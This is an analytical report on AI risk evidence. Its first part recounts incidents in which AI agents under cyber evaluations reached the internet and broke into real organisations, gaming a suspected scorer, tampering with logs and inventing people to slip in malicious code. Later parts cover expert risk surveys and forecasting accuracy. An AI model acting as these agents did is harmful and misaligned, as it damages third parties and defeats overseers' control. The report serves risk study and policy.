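In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into a real company that did have defenders. OpenAI was running them through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own using software tools. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents began reaching the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they took control of parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

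OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

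The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and reject improperly obtained answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat. OpenAI says more simply that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

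The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied passwords, keys and some private data. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change was never released. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

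Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, while investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that its own models were probably the attackers.

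OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. They were already leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 an alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded an internal software service, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on July 7, the day before agents got online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, though OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not then know what the messages between agents meant.

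### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so there were three victims. The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

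The most serious damage occurred when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the second incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic found all three within two days of starting its review in late July. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

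AISI detected its own incident in progress on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system and stopped the tests within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, taking 19 separate actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

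Unlike the two companies, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so they could download tools. Its prompt named the simulated networks they could attack. But according to OpenAI, the agents "were not explicitly told" how they could use the open internet.

### Had anyone named these routes to harm?

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework already included cybersecurity as a category, and OpenAI had treated its newest models as "High" in that category since February 2026. California's SB 53 also already covered cyberattacks by unsupervised models. The law's reporting duty for internal use shows that legislators had considered that a model might do harm before its release.

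The way these incidents happened seems to have surprised everyone involved. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. It now advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Risk models that start from the number of criminal groups rely on that assumption, but no criminal group was involved in this attack. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk, and that it needs to change how it models such threats. This suggests that it had paid too little attention to its own tests in its earlier threat models. AISI, which does not develop frontier models, also misjudged the danger. It had considered open internet access acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

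None of the incidents came close to a legal threshold for critical harm, such as California's billion-dollar one. The documented damage at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims was stolen credentials, copied data, compromised computers and the cost of cleaning up. AISI's agents caused even less damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets an even higher threshold for severe harm.

The Hugging Face attack fits California's description of the conduct, because the agents carried it out with no person directing them. The damage was too small to count as catastrophic, but the law defines a catastrophic *risk*, and an event that did little damage can still be evidence of one. After this attack, a developer would find it hard to argue that an unsupervised model's attack on an outside company is unforeseeable.

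### Dangerous models or badly built tests?

Some researchers had warned for years that capable models would pursue a goal in ways their developers had not authorised. The agents' written reasoning supports this. METR found that agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began soon took part. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent had falsified some entries, though only in small experiments. In all four of its runs in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and continued.

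Training may have encouraged such behaviour. In one training exercise, an OpenAI agent had to rebuild a piece of software. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

The other interpretation is that the tests were mostly to blame. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models, since it had told them that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. The models got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and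 Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. The agents in all these tests were working towards a test result, and Hugging Face's chief executive told The Record that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Ordinary users also get the models with more safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that attempts to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This result may be right, but it is preliminary and comes from the company that makes the products. A developer could not have used those safeguards throughout the original tests, because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do without them.

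The faults in the tests explain how the models were able to act as they did better than they explain why the models did so. OpenAI's tasks were impossible, Anthropic's instructions were false and AISI's were incomplete, so no single mistake accounts for all the incidents. Some of AISI's prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. Organisations that use AI agents will make similar mistakes, so a model that is safe only when its instructions are complete and its task is possible will often be unsafe in practice.

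Two of Anthropic's three incidents fit the second reading fairly well, because the models mostly believed that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.7 and the agents at OpenAI fit the first reading much better. AISI is still unsure whether or when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. None of this shows that a model wanted to cause harm for its own sake, or would have continued if lives had been at stake. Nobody has tested that, and it was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

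### What incident records leave out

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report was the third disclosure, but the number of disclosures is a poor guide to the number of incidents. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months, and the company found it only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. AISI is now checking its past tests for behaviour it may have missed. A victim that notices an attack may not know that an AI model was responsible, or whose model it was. Hugging Face knew it was dealing with an AI agent, but it needed OpenAI to identify the source.

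The known cases also come from organisations that keep detailed records of what their models do and were willing to publish embarrassing findings. A criminal who uses a model in an attack will not publish the logs, and a small business whose AI agent breaks into another company's system may never find out. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, which is somewhat reassuring, but testers are the people most likely to notice such activity.

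The incidents also don't give a reliable rate. Anthropic's 141,006 runs included six break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved action against real people or organisations, or about one in five. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and counted attempts as well as successes, and the Anthropic runs included many different models and tasks. A company therefore can't use either figure to estimate how often its own agents would do the same.

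Incident records are least reliable for rare disasters. Suppose that AI agents cause a small intrusion every month and a $20 billion disaster once every 20 years on average. The disasters cost an average of $1 billion a year, probably far more than all the intrusions together. But there is about an 86 percent chance that three years of records would contain no disaster, and anyone who relied on them would conclude that AI causes only minor damage. In the other 14 percent of cases, the records would make disasters look much too common. Better reporting would help with the small incidents but not with this problem, because three years of records would probably contain no disaster even if every incident were reported.

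Even a well-documented incident can be hard to interpret. The records from OpenAI were so long that METR relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. METR found that these copies made mistakes and sometimes adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and it could not rule out that they had misled it. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that when it edited the report, it took into account that the text might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

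According to The Decoder, METR thinks a fuller investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects this could take weeks or months. Its investigation at OpenAI covered none of these questions.

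## Which harms do experts fear most, and how far apart are they?

Tests cover only a few routes to harm, and incident records reveal little about rare disasters. For most other dangers, the main evidence is expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks. The experts rated AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe, as legislators do. They gave almost the same rating to the concentration of power, competition between developers and the spread of false information. The American laws on frontier models name none of these last three. But when the experts chose their top three concerns, each risk appeared on fewer than 30% of the lists.

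### Twenty-four risks in three rounds

The list of risks comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 groups. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the groups, which range from loss of privacy and toxic content to job losses, environmental harm and AI systems that act against human goals. The Repository is useful for checking whether an assessor has missed a risk, but it does not show which risks are likely, because a risk can be included once somebody has described it.

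Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, which Lorenz and Fritz imitated with language models. The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something the team considered comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The team had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. This left losses between $10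 billion and $100 billion outside every level, a gap the team accepted to avoid adding a sixth.

The team numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and calculated each risk's average severity. Two risks can have the same average but different chances of a catastrophe. For example, a risk averages 3.5 if an expert divides the points equally between substantial and severe harm, which leaves no chance of a catastrophe. It also averages 3.5 if the expert divides them equally among minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm, which gives a catastrophe a 25 percent chance. The table shows the average severity and the chance of a catastrophe for the five risks with the highest averages.

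| Risk | Average severity | Chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with "pragmatic" mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

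"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that people deliberately cause with AI. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system acting against human goals. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could therefore fall under either category.

The averages differ by no more than 0.05 points, so the order of the five means little. The estimated chances of a catastrophe differ more and are more relevant to critical harms. If the harms were ranked by those chances, false information would drop out of the top five. AI misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, had about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and governance failure had about a 14 percent chance.

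The intervals in the table show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They do not show the range of individual opinion, which is much wider. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no additional measures. These figures can't simply be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are related. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the combined chance would be 85 percent. If the categories were mostly different names for the same few events, it would be little higher than the largest single estimate, about 22 percent. The team did not ask the experts about the combined chance.

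In a second scenario, the experts assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Average severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, and the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half. The chance of a catastrophe stayed above 10 percent for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, and above 5 percent for all 24 risks. The team deliberately described the efforts only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a strict licensing system. The lower estimates show that the experts expect reasonable precautions to help, but they do not measure the effect of any particular law.

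### How much did the experts agree?

Each expert could choose three top concerns from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8 percent of experts. It was followed by power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 percent each). If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5 percent would have picked each risk. The leading concern was therefore chosen about twice as often as chance would predict, though nearly three quarters of the experts left it out.

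Some of the disagreement may come from the questions. Experts who gave a risk the same chance of causing a catastrophe may have imagined different routes to it, or different kinds of harm. One wrote that discrimination by biased AI systems would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. Five years of losses at that rate would total $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe on the study's scale without any single disaster. Another expert asked whether the team wanted the total harm from AI or the difference between AI and whatever people would use instead. The expert's example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that works less well for some patients, who may then miss out on a transplant. The number of deaths attributed to the estimate depends on whether the alternative is a better test or no test at all. Choosing a baseline for uplift involves the same difficulty, and the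 survey did not settle it.

The experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so the ranking compares ratings from partly different panels. Environmental harm had the smallest panel, so its place among the five most persistent risks is less certain. People who have chosen to work on a danger may also consider it unusually serious. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the wider panel's top concerns but 20th for severity among the people who study it. This is some evidence that specialists judge risks differently from the wider panel, though here the specialists were less worried.

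Recruitment may have pushed the estimates up as well. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel nominated themselves through a public form or joined through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Those requirements exclude people who don't know the subject, but also many AI researchers who have never thought the risks worth studying. About 79 percent of the participants who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and only nine people worked for frontier AI companies.

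Selection does not explain all of the concern about social harms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, regardless of their interest in risk. More than half thought that six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. This supports the view that these worries are mainstream, but it does not show whether they should rank beside biological weapons.

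Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe within five years as intolerable. This is true, but those frameworks assume that the number is reasonably accurate. The team describes its percentages as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and acknowledges that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10 percent line. The results are better evidence that specialists consider a broad range of harms serious than that any one harm has a 12 or 21 percent chance of occurring.

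The panel agreed more on who should act. It assigned the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

### Experts' concerns and the legal lists

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act partly cover two of the study's five most severe risks: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Their definitions of catastrophic risk do not name the other three, and they leave out cyberattacks that people direct with a model's help, which the Delphi experts counted.

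The European Code of Practice comes slightly closer because it names harmful manipulation. But the Risk Repository separates deliberate disinformation from false information that an AI system spreads by accident, and the accidental kind made the study's top five. A chatbot that gave millions of people the same wrong medical advice would not fit easily under manipulation.

The study and the laws also use "catastrophic" for very different amounts of harm. An attack that killed 51 people would meet the American threshold but count only as "substantial" in the study, where a catastrophe requires about 20,000 times as many deaths. But the study counts losses that build up over years, whereas the American definitions require a single incident. The percentages in the table therefore don't estimate the chance of a legally defined critical harm.

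Researchers who list only catastrophic risks also disagree about which ones to include. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has six: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. The American definitions leave out environmental and geopolitical risk. Environmental harm also stayed above 10 percent in the Delphi study after mitigation.

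Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, offers an explanation for such gaps. He compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. An orphan risk, in his account, is one that matters to society but that the companies' safety arrangements are not organised to address. He identifies four filters that a risk tends to pass before a company adopts it: whether the company can measure it, whether the harm is severe enough, whether anyone can audit the company's response, and how much the response would cost it against competitors. (Maynard developed the paper from one that Anthropic's Fable 5 had written with him, and then rewrote it himself.)

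Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk and rated it from low to critical. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead handle the problem through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Maynard accepts that this was a real response, but it had no published thresholds and no commitment about what the company would do if a model crossed one. In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework brought back much of the same risk as "harmful manipulation".

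Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more probable before it returned to OpenAI's list, but regulators had begun to influence the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it. He credits both California and the European Union with this influence, but the definition in California's SB 53 does not mention manipulation and the European Code does, so the Code is probably the main reason manipulation returned. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory, and a company can list a risk long before it knows how to assess it.

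### Short lists and long ones

There are good reasons to keep a legal list short. Testers can give beginners a model and measure whether it helps them with laboratory work, but no test of a single model can show whether it will concentrate power, because that depends on who owns it, what they charge and how many rivals they have. Responsibility is also hard to assign. A race involves at least two developers, so a regulator could hardly fine one of them for it. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company that slows down bears the loss alone while everyone shares the benefit. Enforcement is easier when a company has made a specific claim about a specific danger, because an official can check it.

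Views gathered by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at a meeting on risk thresholds support part of this case. AIGI (2025) calls quantitative risk modelling best practice in industries such as nuclear safety and aviation, and recommends it for AI wherever possible. Where risks cannot be quantified, it recommends systematic qualitative modelling. On that advice, a risk that is hard to measure should still be assessed, using a different method.

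Other areas of law can deal with some of the missing harms. Saeri and colleagues assign concentrated power and inequality mainly to competition policy, labour protection and similar arrangements, because safeguards inside a model cannot resolve them. Competitive dynamics may not need its own entry. The Repository includes it because a race between developers makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. A law that held every large developer to the same safeguards would reduce that danger.

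The weakness of this answer is that a competition authority or labour ministry may know very little about what a frontier model can do. Reporting rules that cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control do not require a developer to share what it has learned about persuasion or the replacement of workers. Companies also have more reason to pay for tests that they must report, so a risk left off the list because nobody can measure it may stay hard to measure.

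A short list of harms is easiest to defend for duties that could stop a release, because a developer needs to know in advance what it must show. The case for a short list is weaker for reporting, because a developer could describe what it knows about a model's effects on public debate or employment without having to prove that they will stay below a threshold.

### Estimates of human extinction

Public argument about AI experts' fears often concerns extreme outcomes such as human extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the chance of "doom" that range from below 0.01 percent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun,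 to 99.9 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that people define doom differently.

Organised surveys give lower estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, participants estimated roughly a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century, according to Saeri and colleagues. The superforecasters' and subject experts' estimates differed by about a factor of ten.

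AI Impacts, a research group, has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. In the 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues reported, one question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent from 1,489 answers. A quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and another quarter 25 percent or more, according to the figures in Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

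The median doubled between the two surveys, which may reflect a real change of opinion. But only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached for the latest survey responded, so a modest change in who answered could also have moved it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed the question. In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, put little weight on the exact percentage and called researchers' general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" much more telling.

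Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of a public event at Harvard was asked a nearly identical question beforehand, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are not typical, and people who answer a long survey about it may also be atypical, to a lesser degree.

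In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question, five times each. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. That range was 0 to 70 percent for the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023. Newer models gave more similar estimates than older ones, but not higher ones. The typical estimate rose with the model's price, from 7 percent for the cheapest to about 13 percent for the most expensive.

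Kauk does not treat the answers as independent judgments. The models have probably learned from published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The answers cannot all come from the latest AI Impacts median, because about half of the models were released before March 2026, at least six months before that median was published. The models may have absorbed older surveys, or the many personal estimates of around 10 percent in news reports. Someone who consulted several chatbots would get the impression that researchers agree when they do not. The narrow spread of the answers, like that of the simulated expert panels, is a poor guide to the real uncertainty.

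### Why nobody can average these numbers

| Who answered | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from one type of risk | To late 2030 | Mean of 12.8–21.5% for the five most severe risks |
| Participants in forecasting tournaments, as Saeri and colleagues cite them | A catastrophe with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
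| Participants in the Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | Roughly 3% |
| AI researchers in 2023, Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers in December 2024, SMARTmania | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None reported | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Language models, Kauk | Same question as in 2023 | No limit | Median 10% |
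| Evan Hubinger, L.A. Times | Human extinction | Ten years | More than 10% |

An expert can give very different probabilities for different AI harms and time frames without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 2 percent chance of extinction within ten years and a 5 percent chance this century. She puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time, at 13 percent, because people might survive but lose control of their future. She also sees a 20 percent chance that AI will kill a million people or cost $100 billion by 2030. The average of her four answers is 10 percent, but that is not her estimate for any of these outcomes. If four experts shared all her views but each answered a different question, they would seem to disagree by as much as a factor of ten.

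Some estimates are also conditional. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimates a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with him, but saw a 50 percent chance of such measures and thought they would cut the risk to 10 percent, would put the overall risk at 40 percent. The same article quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent without stating a period. The two figures cannot be meaningfully compared as they stand.

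Surveys also leave out people who reject the question. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. An average of numerical answers cannot include her view, and entering it as zero would misrepresent it.

Researchers' views on policy don't show which harms they fear or how likely they think those harms are. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour this because they see a 1 percent chance of extinction, or because they expect job losses and see no chance of extinction. Someone who considers extinction practically impossible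 could still expect an AI-assisted attack that kills 51 people, which is enough deaths to meet the American definitions.

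## How well have experts predicted these risks?

Some experts' predictions about AI can now be checked against what happened. Almost all of these predictions concern steps toward a harm, such as a model's score on a virology test, rather than the harm itself. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two detailed studies on biological risk. In one, models matched leading virologists on a written test years earlier than experts expected. In the other, experts expected models to help beginners in the laboratory much more than the models did.

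### An ability that arrived early

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarised the first study, a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years.

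The institute then described 13 abilities that AI models might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert estimated that if models could do this, the yearly risk would be 1.5 percent, or one epidemic every 67 years. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected models to reach this level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached it when the institute and SecureBio tested the model in April 2025. Models had probably also gained a second ability on the list, answering long written questions about biological threats.

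The experts had therefore based their risk estimates for 2028 on a mistaken view of what models would be able to do by then. Taken literally, their answers implied a risk closer to 1.5 percent than 0.3 percent. But when the institute asked a different panel a similar question after the o3 result was public, the median was again 0.3 percent. The second panel had a larger share of superforecasters, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, because superforecasters and experts had given similar answers in the first study.

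The form of the question may explain more. People who expected an ability after 2030 but had to imagine it in early 2026 were picturing a world where AI was advancing much faster than they had thought. Their 1.5 percent may reflect that whole world rather than one test score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses elections to illustrate the problem. If a bad economy helps the opposition win, a forecast of the economy "if the opposition wins" will be pessimistic even if the opposition would do no damage.

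The experts' answers to other hypothetical questions are also hard to reconcile. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly lower than for a good score on a written test. One would expect the ability to make the virus to matter far more than a test score. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected safeguards to work, but their exact numbers deserve little weight.

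### Forecasting the laboratory trial

In the second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of Active Site's trial with beginners. The table shows each group's median forecast of the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
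|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. At a success rate of 27 percent, about 21 of the 77 people with AI models would have succeeded, but only four did. The trial's designers had made a similar overestimate when they planned its size.

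The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated the beginners' ability. Their medians imply that AI models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that the models would double it. The trial gives strong evidence that 27 or 40 percent was too high, but it was too small to rule out a doubling from a low starting rate. The superforecasters could therefore still be right about the models' relative effect.

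The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. If virologists as a whole forecast no differently from the others, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for the AI group about 6.5 percent of the time. For the gap between superforecasters and all the experts, the figure is 24 percent. Parry and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from their respondents and found the same order in more than 75 percent of them. They call the order robust, which seems too strong because it may have changed in nearly a quarter of the samples.

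The same 77 people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the middle half of estimates spanned a narrower range.

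Some of this agreement probably came from the evidence. According to METR, how well beginners could do without AI had been a major point of dispute, and the trial measured this. But people also tend to move towards a group's opinion when they see it, whether or not the group is right. The forecasters saw the results and the other forecasts at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The range may also have been affected by the 12 people who did not return.

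The forecasters changed their minds much more about the trial itself. They now expected 7 percent of people with AI models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Before the results, their median forecast for the weaker models of 2025 had been 27 percent. They may have overcorrected, because some of the 2025 participants failed after following bad advice that newer models no longer give. Repeating the trial would test these forecasts only roughly, because the middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6 to 7.5 percent, and in a group of 77 only one result, five successes, falls within that range.

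### The record on test scores

The two studies suggest that experts underestimate how quickly AI test scores will rise and overestimate how much AI will help people in practice. Other forecasts mostly support the point about test scores. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the 3 percent estimate of extinction from AI, asked 169 people 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts for the first 38 questions to have an answer. Four concerned AI results: three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average across these four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent chance, and domain experts had given them a 24.6 percent chance.

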